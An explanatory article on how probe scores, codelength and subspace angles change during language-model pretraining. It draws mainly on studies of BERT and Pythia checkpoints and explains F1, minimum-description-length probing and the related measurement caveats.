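# When task scores and internal measures disagree during language-model pretraining

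## What is measured during pretraining?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words in a text. During pretraining, the long first stage of building one, the network predicts words across billions of words of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the next predictions slightly better. Developers can save copies of the model during pretraining, and researchers who measure those copies sometimes find that one measure levels off while another keeps changing.

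In the best-known case, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (*Subspace Chronicles*, 2023) trained small classifiers to label each word as a noun, a verb and so on, using only the internal states of Google's language model BERT. By about step 10,000 of a two-million-step training run, the classifiers' score had passed 90% of its final value. BERT's internal states kept changing after that, and the part-of-speech labels could be encoded from them in fewer bits. Both measures come from the classifiers, which the researchers trained afterwards, and nobody tested BERT's own answers. The results therefore don't establish that BERT kept learning grammar after its task performance had stopped improving.

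### Steps, checkpoints and seeds

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, uses the context "I like my coffee with cream and". The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the text continues with "sugar", the training algorithm changes the weights so that "sugar" becomes a little more probable in such contexts. The loss, or error, on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the loss is 2 bits if the probability was one in four and 10 bits if it was one in 1,024. A loss curve plots the average over many tokens, so it can fall smoothly even when particular skills arrive at different times. For BERT, the training algorithm hides about 15% of the tokens, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides.

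A training step is one batch of predictions followed by one update of the weights. Researchers usually date events by step, which is convenient within one family of models but misleading when comparing families. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) used batches of 2,097,152 tokens, so 10,000 steps cover about 21 billion tokens. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues put 10,000 steps of BERT training at 133 million tokens, less than a hundredth as many.

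A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point during pretraining. Each training run also has a seed, the random number that fixes its starting weights, the order of its data, or both. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) warn in *The MultiBERTs* that a result from one checkpoint of one run may not hold for the training procedure in general. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten runs of a model with 410 million parameters (weights), changing only the seed. Two of the ten had sudden spikes in their loss and finished well behind the rest in accuracy.

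A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector (a list of numbers) for the token, called its representation or hidden state at that layer. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, and the 410-million-parameter Pythia model has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per vector. In a model that predicts the next token, the last token's final representation goes to the readout, which turns it into probabilities. The other vectors are normally discarded unless a researcher saves them.

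### Probes and their scores

A probe is a small classifier trained on those vectors. To train one, a researcher takes sentences in which people have labelled each word, runs them through the model with its weights frozen, and fits the probe to predict the labels from the recorded representations. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences. The part-of-speech probe in the BERT study takes a weighted average of a token's representations across the layers and multiplies it by a 768-by-51 weight matrix, where 51 is the number of classes in the labelling scheme.

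The usual score for such a probe is F1, which combines two quantities. Suppose a probe labels 100 words, of which 90 are nouns and 10 are adverbs:

| | True nouns | True adverbs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe's label: noun | 88 | 8 |
| Probe's label: adverb | 2 | 2 |

Precision is the share of the probe's uses of a label that are correct. For adverbs it is 2 out of 4, or 0.50. Recall is the share of a label's true cases that the probe finds, which for adverbs is 2 out of 10, or 0.20. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and stays close to the lower one. It is 0.29 for adverbs and 0.95 for nouns. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores, here 0.62. Accuracy is 90% because 90 of the 100 labels are correct, even though the probe misses 8 of the 10 adverbs.

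Müller-Eberstein and colleagues chose macro-F1 because in some of their tasks, such as finding names in a text, most words carry the label "none of these", and a probe could label most words correctly without finding a single name. But macro-F1 can hide a large change in one class during training. With 51 classes, each class counts for about 2% of the score, however common it is. If F1 rose from 0.80 to 0.90 on singular nouns alone, macro-F1 would rise by about 0.002, which would look flat on most graphs.

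Opitz (2024) points out in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that researchers also use "macro-F1" for a second formula, which averages precision and recall over the classes before taking their harmonic mean. In the example above, this formula gives 0.64 instead of 0.62. That difference is harmless, but Opitz and Burst (2019) showed in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that the gap can reach 0.5.

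In the BERT study, "converged" means above 90% of the final F1. A score that crosses this threshold may still be climbing, and the threshold can't be located until the run is over. The definition also takes no account of where the score began. Part-of-speech probes scored above 60% on BERT models at step 0, before any training. A model with random weights still gives each word its own fixed vector, and the probe can probably memorise which vectors go with which label. A score that starts at 0.60 and ends at 0.90 counts as converged from 0.81, when it has made 70% of its total gain.

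### Four sources of evidence

Probing is one of several ways to measure a checkpoint. Trott's coffee sentence can illustrate them all, in order from the model's output inwards.

The most direct evidence is a generated answer. The researcher either lets the model continue the sentence and checks whether it writes "sugar", or asks it whether "like" is a verb here, and marks the answer right or wrong. The share of right answers over many questions is the model's accuracy, which is what most people mean by its performance. Accuracy is a coarse measure because the probability of "sugar" could rise from 0.30 to 0.60 without changing the answer, if "sugar" was already the top choice.

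A model's output probabilities can improve while its task score stays the same. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses them to test small models, which often score no better than chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. The measure is the negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. If the correct answer is "sugar" and the model gives it a probability of one in four, the result is 2 bits divided by five bytes, or 0.4 bits per byte. This number can fall for a long time before the model gets its first question right. Generated answers and output probabilities are both behavioural measures, because a researcher can compute them without looking inside the model.

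A probe score is computed from the model's internal representations. Here the researcher feeds the representation of "like" to a part-of-speech probe. The correct label is "verb", but in "it tastes like coffee" the same word is a preposition, so a probe that had only memorised one label per word would get one of the two sentences wrong. The probe doesn't use the readout, so its label doesn't depend on what the model would have written next.

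The measures furthest from the output describe the representations themselves. The main ones are codelength (the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with the help of the representations), subspace angle (how far the directions that a probe uses have turned) and effective rank (roughly how many dimensions the vectors occupy). Each is computed over a pool of thousands of vectors, so a single sentence is not enough to measure it. Codelength and subspace angle are closer to the probe score than effective rank is, because they require a trained probe and therefore human labels, whereas effective rank requires only the vectors.

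### Where two measures can disagree

A probe's F1 on part of speech is a task score, but it measures how well the probe predicts the labels from the model's representations, not how well the model does the task. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that the model and the probe are trained separately, on different data and for different tasks. Good probe performance shows that the representations correlate with the labels, but not whether the model uses that information when it predicts a word. BERT, for example, fills in hidden words and never outputs a part-of-speech label. A probe that scores above 60% on random weights is getting some of its score from its own training.

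It matters which two measures disagree. In the BERT case, both come from the same probe, whose F1 has almost stopped rising while its codelength is still falling, and neither measures the model's behaviour.

A probe can also conflict with the model's outputs. In the Pythia models, van der Wal and colleagues found that the probes had improved substantially by about step 1,000, while the models still did badly on a test of gender agreement, which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. The models seem to have contained information that they were not yet using. But the same study found that scores on the test first improved between steps 100 and 1,000, so the gap is a matter of degree.

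Two behavioural measures can also disagree with each other. The same researchers tracked accuracy on multiple-choice questions and how closely each checkpoint's answers matched those of the final checkpoint. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, accuracy dropped in every model size except the largest, while agreement with the final answers kept rising. The smaller models were converging on their final answers, including some wrong ones, which the accuracy curve alone would not have shown.

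### Why researchers study checkpoints

Most research on language models examines finished models. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that some features of a finished model make sense only when we know how it was trained. One of their examples is neurons that respond to a single class of output. These once seemed a promising way to understand a network, but later work found that they harm performance, and a study of training then explained them as leftovers from its early phase. Measuring a model during training also has practical uses. A developer who sees midway through training that a model is starting to memorise private text can still change the data, and partly trained checkpoints of a large model predict what it will finally memorise better than smaller finished models do.

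This work depends on access to intermediate checkpoints, but many organisations that publish a model's weights publish only the final ones. Much of the work uses three model families. Google's MultiBERTs repeat BERT's training with different seeds. The research group EleutherAI designed Pythia for studies of training, with every model seeing the same data in the same order, and PolyPythias later added more seeds. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the first OLMo models in February 2024, according to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), and has since published new generations with their data and code.

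| Family | Models | Checkpoints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MultiBERTs (2021) | One size, 25 seeds | 28 intermediate ones for each of five seeds, the first at step 20,000 |
| Pythia (2023) | Eight sizes, 70 million to 12 billion parameters | 154 per model, from step 0 to step 143,000 |
| PolyPythias (2025) | Five sizes, 14 to 410 million parameters, ten seeds each | 154 per run |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7 and 32 billion parameters | All intermediate ones, over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining |
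| Olmicro (2026) | Five sizes, 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters | 1,707 in total |

Widely spaced checkpoints can miss changes that happen early in training. By the first trained MultiBERTs checkpoint, at step 20,000, many probe scores were already close to their final values. To see the rise to the part-of-speech plateau, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues had to repeat the early part of training, saving 29 more checkpoints for each of five seeds.

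Pythia's age is also a limitation. Its largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* points out. Ai2 released Olmicro in November 2026 to bring Pythia's approach to newer models. The BERT study and its successor on PolyPythias, which together supply the main comparison of probe scores with codelength and subspace angle, used no model larger than 410 million parameters. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues expect larger models to behave similarly but say this still needs checking.

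## How are compression and subspace change calculated?

A probe can score well even on an untrained model, because the probe itself can learn part of the task. Codelength is meant to account for this by increasing with the amount the probe has to learn. The subspace angle instead compares the probes themselves from one checkpoint to the next, regardless of their scores.

A probe can be almost as accurate on a random network as on a trained one. Voita and Titov showed this with ELMo, a 2018 language model, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). ELMo's bottom layer does not use context, but its two upper layers do. They replaced the weights of the upper layers with random matrices, and part-of-speech probes on those layers still reached 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% on the best layer of the trained model.

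### Control tasks

One way to find out how much a probe learns by itself is to train it on a control task that has nothing to do with grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label and used that label wherever the word occurred. For example, "coffee" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence. Because the labels are random, a probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

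On ELMo's first contextual layer, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the control labels right, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes had nearly the same accuracy on the real task, but the larger one could have memorised most of its answers. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units reduced control accuracy to 80.6%, while accuracy on the real task fell by only 0.1 points.

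Selectivity also has problems. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues point out that the ideal probe for a control task is a lookup table. They question why memorisation should be penalised, since learning words is a large part of learning a language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the researchers switched from a trained model to a random one. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, changing the model should have made no difference, so it must also depend partly on how easily a probe can recognise a word from its vector. Researchers who rely on selectivity also have to tune the probe until it is selective enough, and there is no agreed threshold.

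### Labels as a message

Voita and Titov evaluated probes by the length of a message instead of by accuracy. Alice and Bob both have the representations of a list of tokens, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, sending one of 45 equally likely labels takes log₂ 45 bits, or about 5.5. If Alice and Bob share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits when p is 0.9.

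But Bob doesn't have Alice's probe, so her message has to convey that too. Otherwise she could train a huge probe to memorise every label and then send almost nothing. The codelength is the total number of bits needed to convey the labels and the probe, and there are two ways to calculate it.

In the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels at the full 5.5 bits each. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, using the same algorithm and seed, and Alice uses hers to encode the next 0.1%. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process with blocks that roughly double in size, until the last block covers half the dataset. If the labels follow a simple pattern, the probe learns it early and the later blocks take few bits. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*,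 apply the same kind of code to fine-tuning whole models. They warn that the total depends on the learning algorithm and the order of the examples.

In the variational code, Alice does send the weights. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used this version on the BERT checkpoints, and van der Wal and colleagues used it on the PolyPythias.

### The variational codelength, term by term

Suppose first that Alice sends every weight as a 32-bit number. The part-of-speech probe for BERT has 768 × 51 = 39,168 weights, so she would send more than 1.2 million bits. Most of that precision is unnecessary, because many weights could shift a little without changing any label.

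The variational code avoids this waste by giving each weight a distribution, with a mean and a spread, instead of a single value. Call the distribution over all the weights β. Alice and Bob also agree in advance on a prior, γ, which describes the weights they expect before either has seen a label. Alice draws a set of weights θ from β and sends it, at a cost of −log₂ γ(θ) bits. She gets −log₂ β(θ) bits back, because any draw from β would do, and she can use her choice of draw to carry other data to Bob. Information theorists call this the bits-back argument. On average, the probe costs

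KL(β ‖ γ) = E_β[log₂ β(θ) − log₂ γ(θ)]

where E_β means the average over draws from β. This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between β and γ.

For example, if the prior γ for each weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight whose distribution matches the prior takes 0 bits to encode. A weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 takes 1.2 bits, and reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 raises this to 3.3 bits. A probe therefore takes many bits to encode if many of its weights must be far from zero or precise.

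The labels cost −log₂ p bits each, as before, except that Alice now averages over the possible draws of the weights. Adding the two parts gives the full formula:

L = E_β[−Σ log₂ p_θ(y | x)] + KL(β ‖ γ)

Here x is a token's representation, y is its label, and the sum runs over the whole training set. The training algorithm minimises L directly, so the probe becomes more complicated only where that saves more bits in encoding the labels than it adds in encoding the weights.

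In the BERT study's prior, each weight has a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation |z|, and all 51 weights attached to one of the 768 dimensions share the same z. The prior on z is proportional to 1/|z|, which favours values near zero. When z shrinks, all 51 weights shrink with it and the probe in effect stops using that dimension, which makes the prior "sparsity-inducing". The integral of 1/|z| is infinite, so γ isn't a proper probability distribution and the zero point of the KL term is set by convention. That convention affects the ratio of the KL terms at two checkpoints but not the difference between them.

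Codelength can distinguish a real task from a control task when accuracy does not. On ELMo's bottom layer, Voita and Titov found higher accuracy on the control task (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the codelength was also longer for the control labels (267 kilobits) than for the real ones (163). Of ten probe designs tested on this layer, eight had higher accuracy on the control task, but all ten had a shorter codelength for the real task. The online code gave similar results (302 kilobits for the control task and 173 for the real one). The pruning also left a much smaller probe for the real task. Its two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49, compared with 214 and 137 for the control task.

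Researchers still combine the two methods. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), a study of the time-series model Chronos, uses an online code on the assumption that a selective probe will not compress the control labels. Probes on ELMo would have failed that test, because the control labels on its bottom layer took up 19 times less space than in a code that uses the same number of bits for every label. Once a probe has memorised a word's control label, it saves bits every time the word recurs.

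### The codelength ratio

The number of bits depends on the size of the dataset, so Müller-Eberstein and colleagues divide each checkpoint's codelength by the same model's codelength at step 0. The resulting codelength ratio starts at 1, and lower values mean more compression.

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher probes three checkpoints of one model with the same 5,000 labels, and the probe's F1 is 0.90 each time.

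| | Labels (bits) | Probe (bits) | Codelength (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 12,000 | 1.00 |
| Checkpoint A | 3,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 0.50 |
| Checkpoint B | 2,900 | 1,100 | 4,000 | 0.33 |
| Checkpoint C | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 0.33 |

From A to B, the codelength falls by 2,000 bits, 1,900 of which come from the probe. The labels are about as predictable as before, but a simpler set of weights now predicts them. From A to C, the probe takes the same number of bits, but it predicts the labels more confidently. Each label takes 0.2 bits instead of 0.6, which is what would happen if the probability of every correct label rose from 0.66 to 0.87.

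F1 stays the same in both cases because it depends only on which label gets the highest probability, not on the size of the weights. A noun counts the same whether the probe gives the noun label a probability of 0.66 or 0.87. Codelength can also get worse while F1 stays the same. If the probe gives a correct label a probability of 1 in 1,024, that label adds 10 bits, as much as 50 labels at 0.2 bits each, so a few very confident mistakes can cancel a lot of progress on other labels.

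B and C have the same ratio for different reasons. Voita and Titov plot the two parts of the codelength separately. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues plot only the ratio of the totals, so their curves don't show whether BERT's part-of-speech labels were becoming more predictable or just predictable with a simpler probe.

### Subspace angles

A linear probe's weights also define a task subspace within the representation space. The part-of-speech probe's weight matrix has 51 columns, one for each class, and each column is a direction in a 768-dimensional space. The probe scores a class by how far a token's vector extends along that class's direction. The task subspace consists of all weighted combinations of the columns.

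To compare the subspaces of two probes, A and B, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues take four steps:

1. Replace the columns of each weight matrix with perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same subspace. These are the orthonormal bases Q_A and Q_B.
2. Multiply them to get M = Q_Aᵀ Q_B. Each entry of M is the cosine of the angle between a direction from A and a direction from B.
3. Find the singular values of M. This amounts to turning each basis within its own subspace until the directions pair off as closely as possible. The singular values are the cosines for those pairs.
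4. Take the arccosine of each singular value. A value of 1 gives 0 degrees, and a value of 0 gives 90 degrees.

In a two-dimensional example with one-column probes, probe A is (2, 0) and probe B is (3, 3). Step 1 shortens them to (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). M is then the single number 0.71, which is also its only singular value. The arccosine of that value is 45 degrees.

Multiplying probe A by ten gives (20, 0). Step 1 turns it into (1, 0) again, so the angle between the old and new A is zero despite the large change in weights. This is useful for comparing checkpoints because if a model doubled the length of all its vectors, a probe with weights half as large would give the same answers, and that should not count as a change of subspace.

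The same step also discards important information. Swapping the noun and verb columns leaves the subspace unchanged, even though the probe would then label every noun as a verb. The angle compares only the directions two probes use, ignoring how those directions map to labels. It also gives every direction equal weight, so one that barely affects the probe's answers counts as much as one that determines most of them. And if the whole representation space rotates, the angle will be large even if the model has learned nothing.

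With more than one column, the procedure returns a list of angles. Two planes in three-dimensional space that cross at 30 degrees share a line, so their angles are 0 and 30 degrees. A part-of-speech probe can give 51 angles. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues report a single number per task but don't explain in their paper how they get it from the list. It could be the mean, which for the two planes is 15 degrees, or the largest angle, which is 30. If it is the mean, a value of 45 degrees could come from every direction turning by 45 degrees, or from half staying put and half turning by 90.

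How much overlap an angle indicates also depends on the number of classes. The angles between two random 51-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space, the case for parts of speech, range from roughly 60 to 90 degrees. For two-dimensional subspaces, which a probe for positive or negative sentiment gives, nearly all the angles are above 80 degrees. An angle of 65 degrees is therefore much stronger evidence of overlap for sentiment than for parts of speech.

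### What the numbers depend on

Both measures depend on choices unrelated to the language model, such as the prior on the probe's weights. The prior determines how many bits are needed to encode each weight, so a different prior gives a different codelength. It also affects the angle, because a prior that pushes some weights to zero changes which directions the probe uses.

The amount of labelled data matters even more. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) calculated online codelengths for predicting part of speech from ELMo's layers. With 461 labelled examples, the bottom layer's codelength was 12% shorter than the first contextual layer's. With 474,838 examples, the contextual layer's codelength was 43% shorter. A predictor can learn to label parts of speech roughly from the bottom layer with few examples,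 but it needs context to label them more accurately.

The invented checkpoints show the same dependence in the variational code. If the dataset were ten times larger and the probes took the same number of bits to describe (in practice the number would grow, but slowly), the code would be 33,000 bits long for checkpoint A and 30,100 for checkpoint B. The drop from A to B would shrink from 33% to 9%, with no change in the model. This does little harm within one task, because Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used the same labels at every checkpoint. Comparisons between tasks are less safe, because their part-of-speech data has about 116,000 training sentences and their data on grammatical dependencies has about 12,500.

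Whitney and colleagues suggest counting only the loss above a chosen target. The count stops growing once the probe reaches the target. If the probe never reaches it, the researcher knows the data was insufficient. Donoway and colleagues subtract the trained model's loss on new data. That loss is easier to obtain than the best possible loss.

Calculating subspace angles requires linear probes, so Müller-Eberstein and colleagues chose them, accepting that such probes may miss more complex information, for instance in question answering. A non-linear probe would still have a codelength, but its subspace would be curved, so the four steps above would not apply.

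The last choice is how to weight the layers. The probe learns how much weight to give the input vectors and each of BERT's 12 layers, so the weight can shift from lower layers to higher ones between two checkpoints. If the angle also changes, the cause may be the new weighting, changes in the layers themselves, or both.

### Information or ease of extraction?

Pimentel and colleagues raise a more basic objection about what a probe should measure. They argue that it should measure mutual information, the number of bits by which a token's representation reduces uncertainty about its label. According to a theorem called the data-processing inequality, no computation on a sentence can add information about its labels. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, so they can't contain more grammatical information than the sentence does. They don't contain less either if different sentences always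 get different vectors, because someone could then in principle recover the words from the vectors.

A network with random weights almost certainly meets that condition too. By this definition, BERT has the same amount of part-of-speech information at step 0 as at step two million, and training can change only how easy the information is to extract.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of the mutual information. They compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, in eleven languages. BERT's vectors gave more information about part of speech in only five of them, and in English the gain was 0.16 bits out of 3.61. In most of the other languages the estimate for BERT was lower than for fastText, which the theory rules out. They attributed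 the lower estimates to limited training data, and took the results as a sign that the field needed a formal definition of ease of extraction.

Several definitions have appeared since. Voita and Titov accept that mutual information limits how far a probe can compress the labels, but mutual information doesn't account for the probe's complexity. Two representations with the same mutual information can have very different codelengths if one needs a much more complicated probe. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) starts with an intercepted message in code. By the standard definition, the encrypted message is highly informative about the enemy's plans, even to someone who can't decrypt it. The paper instead defines information relative to what a reader can compute. By that definition, decrypting the message creates usable information, and training a language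 model might too.

Two of the original critics also revised their position. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) say that the earlier argument covered only the case of unlimited data, in which nobody would need a pretrained model. Their new measure is the information that a probe can extract after a given number of labelled examples. It can be negative when examples are very few, as it was for probes on BERT's vectors, which overfitted and did worse than guessing from the label frequencies. Pimentel and Cotterell prefer this measure to codelength because it settles at a fixed value as the dataset grows, while codelength keeps rising.

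These replies answer the objection, but they make the amount of information depend on the model used to extract it as well as on the representations. For the BERT checkpoints, that model is a linear probe with a sparse prior and a fixed set of human labels. BERT's own upper layers are non-linear and learned from a different task, so information that is easy for the probe to extract may not be easy for them, and vice versa.

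## What keeps changing after probe scores level off?

In BERT, the codelength for parts of speech kept falling and the task subspace kept turning after the probe's F1 had levelled off. A later study repeated the measurements on 50 training runs of Pythia models, which predict the next token. The subspaces again kept turning, but the codelength levelled off at about the same step as F1.

Earlier researchers had seen probe scores level off early in training. In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) probed an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time. The probe scores barely moved during training, although the representations and the model's word predictions changed a great deal. They instead compared the representations directly with those of other networks and found that the model learned parts of speech before topics. In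 *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) followed ALBERT, a version of BERT whose layers share their weights, for a million steps. Part-of-speech F1 rose for 100,000 steps and then stayed flat, while F1 on semantic roles (who did what to whom) peaked at about 150,000 steps and then fell slightly. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that probes for linguistic labels in RoBERTa, another relative of BERT, made 97% of their improvement in the first 20% of training. On most of their tests of facts and common sense, the model took more than half of training to come as close to its best score.

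### Nine tasks over two million steps

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues combined 145 published BERT checkpoints with 145 early ones they trained themselves, again with five seeds. Probing all 290 on nine tasks took 2,610 runs. BERT's original training text is not public, so they assembled similar text from Wikipedia and a collection of books. They continued their own runs to step 40,000 and confirmed that the probe scores matched those of the published checkpoints.

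The probe predicts a label for every token, even when a whole text has only one label. In a negative film review, for example, each token is labeled "negative", and the probe predicts that label from the token's representation alone.

| Task | What the probe predicts | F1 during training |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | One of 51 word classes | Converges by about step 10,000 |
| Topic | Which of 20 newsgroups a text comes from | Converges by about step 10,000 |
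| Semantic tags | One of 69 categories of meaning | Similar, but more variable |
| Dependencies | A word's grammatical relation to another word | Rises most before step 10,000, converges at about 100,000 |
| Coreference | Whether a token belongs to a phrase that refers to the same thing as another phrase | Rises most before step 10,000, converges at about 100,000 |
| Named entities | Whether a token belongs to a name, date or number, and of what kind | Still rising after step 100,000 |
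| Sentiment | Whether a review is positive or negative | Early rise, then a small one after step 100,000 |
| Inference | Whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | Early rise, then a small one after step 100,000 |
| Question answering | Whether a token belongs to the answer | Small gains after step 100,000, mostly near the 50% expected from guessing |

Most of the improvement in F1 came between steps 1,000 and 10,000. BERT's loss on its own training tasks had begun to fall after about 100 steps.

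The codelength ratios followed the same course at first. After step 10,000, the ratio for parts of speech kept falling, although F1 had converged by the study's definition. Codelength also kept improving for coreference, question answering and inference, where F1 gained little.

Question answering shows how this can happen. Most tokens in a passage are not part of the answer, so a probe that labels every token "outside the answer" gets an F1 above 0.95 on that class and 0 on the other, for a macro-F1 of about 0.5. Suppose the probability it gives to the correct label of each answer token rises from 0.02 to 0.20. "Outside" is still the more probable label, so the predicted labels and F1 do not change, but encoding the correct label of each answer token takes 2.3 bits instead of 5.6. A simpler probe could also have shortened the code.

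The late gains were probably small compared with the early ones. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues plot them but don't give a number for parts of speech. They estimate that most tasks came close to 90% of their final codelength and F1 within 10,000 to 100,000 steps.

### Turning subspaces and shifting layers

The subspace angles measure how far each task subspace turned between one checkpoint and the next. The subspaces turned especially sharply around step 100, then less sharply until step 1,000. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000 they turned by about 45 degrees per checkpoint, and by the end of training the angle was between 5 and 20 degrees.

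These angles understate how much the turning slowed down, because the later checkpoints are farther apart. Checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in the steep phase, but more than 70,000 steps apart on average after step 20,000. A subspace turns far faster if it moves 45 degrees in 1,000 steps than if it moves 20 degrees in 70,000.

The learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, does not seem to fully explain this pattern. In BERT it rises for the first 10,000 steps and then declines until the end, but the sharp turn came at around step 100, when the rate was still a small fraction of its peak. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also point out that the angles do not strictly follow the learning rate.

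The angles between the subspaces of models with different seeds stayed above 80 degrees throughout training. The five models had very similar F1 scores, so probes can do equally well with almost unrelated directions. The training text mattered less than the seed. The researchers' own early models started from the same weights as the published ones but were trained on slightly different text, and their subspaces were about 60 degrees from those of the published models.

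The probes also drew on different layers as training went on. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues summarise this with a centre of gravity, the average layer number weighted by how much the probe uses each layer. A probe that relies equally on layers 4 and 8 has a centre of gravity of 6. For all nine tasks, the centre of gravity dropped into the lower half of the model between steps 100 and 1,000 and then rose until about step 10,000. Over the next several hundred thousand steps, it moved lower for topic, settled in the middle layers for the grammatical tasks, and moved higher for sentiment and inference. Unlike the angles, these averages were much the same for every seed.

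Related tasks also shared directions. The subspaces for parts of speech and dependencies, both grammatical tasks, overlapped a great deal. Overlap between related tasks was strongest between about 10,000 and 100,000 steps and then weakened. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues interpret the late changes in layers and subspaces as specialisation, with each task coming to rely on its own part of the model.

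### Gains that the average hides

Some of the late change was continued improvement on the tasks. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues calculated F1 separately for broad word classes and found that most had levelled off by step 10,000, but nouns kept improving. In the named-entity task, times and numbers also levelled off, while persons and organisations made large gains later. Pronouns and determiners are small, closed sets of words that occur constantly in the training text. New nouns and names keep appearing, and the researchers suggest that BERT represents them better as it is trained on more of them.

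This matters for the comparison with codelength, which sums bits over all tokens and so gives common classes more weight than macro-F1 does. Suppose a quarter of tokens are nouns, and the bits needed to encode a noun's label fall from 0.6 to 0.4 while every other label stays at 0.4. The total bits for all labels then fall by 11%. If F1 on the four noun labels rises by 0.03 at the same time, macro-F1 rises by only about 0.002.

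Part of the disagreement in BERT may therefore come from how the two measures average results, rather than from a difference between what a probe gets right and how compactly the model encodes it. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compare codelength only with macro-F1. Comparing it with plain accuracy would help separate the two explanations, because accuracy, like codelength, gives common classes more weight.

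BERT also learned some kinds of dependency earlier than others. Functional relations, such as the link between a determiner and its noun, settled early. Relations between clauses converged closer to step 100,000, and modifiers improved more strongly after that. Sentiment and inference scores rose a second time around then. The researchers suggest that BERT was learning to combine information over longer stretches of text, though they did not test this directly.

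The researchers tested whether late training helped the probes transfer to other kinds of text. For three tasks, they trained probes on newswire, broadcast news and magazines, and tested them on conversations and web pages. For dependencies and sentiment, they tested the probes on tweets. Scores were generally lower on the new texts, but the curves had the same shape. Long pretraining improved sentiment scores more on tweets than on film reviews, but scores never improved only on unfamiliar text. The ordinary test scores had therefore not missed a general improvement in transfer late in pretraining.

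Finally, the researchers fine-tuned whole models from five checkpoints: steps 0, 1,000, 5,000, 20,000 and two million. Fine-tuning, unlike probing, changes the model's weights. On parts of speech, a model fine-tuned from random weights did as well as one fine-tuned from the last checkpoint, so the fine-tuned score on this task is almost no guide to what pretraining achieved. Most tasks reached 90–95% of their final score when fine-tuning began from step 20,000. Scores on dependencies improved substantially after that, and question answering only became usable with longer pretraining. Later pretraining also helped fine-tuned models on unfamiliar text, especially on harder tasks. The researchers tested no checkpoint between 20,000 and two million steps, so the later gains could have come at any point in that range.

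Chiang and colleagues had found similarly small late gains in ALBERT. Fine-tuning from step 250,000 gave an average of 80.23 on a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 81.50 for the best later result. In both studies, models became more useful with further training after probe scores had levelled off, but by less than the amount of extra training might suggest.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues note that BERT is small, that they used linear probes, and that their study is correlational. They observed representations and scores changing together, but did not alter the training to test whether one change caused the other.

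### Fifty Pythia runs

Van der Wal and colleagues applied the same type of probe to the 50 PolyPythias runs, ten at each of five model sizes. They used seven tasks, which were all those in the BERT study except question answering and inference.

F1 and the codelength ratio both began to improve at around step 1,000. F1 climbed until about step 10,000 and was then stable on most tasks, except in the smaller models. The codelength ratio also settled at around step 10,000. Its final value on grammatical tasks was similar across model sizes, but on semantic tasks, such as sentiment, models with more than 100 million parameters ended 5 to 10 percentage points lower than smaller ones.

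The subspace angles rose until about step 1,000, stayed high until step 10,000 and then fell to around 20 degrees by the end. They roughly followed the learning rate, which peaked at around step 2,000. In the 14-million-parameter models, F1 and codelength could get worse while the subspaces still turned by these smaller angles late in training, so continued turning does not by itself indicate improvement.

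| | BERT | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 110 million | 14 to 410 million |
| Seeds | 5 | 10 for each size |
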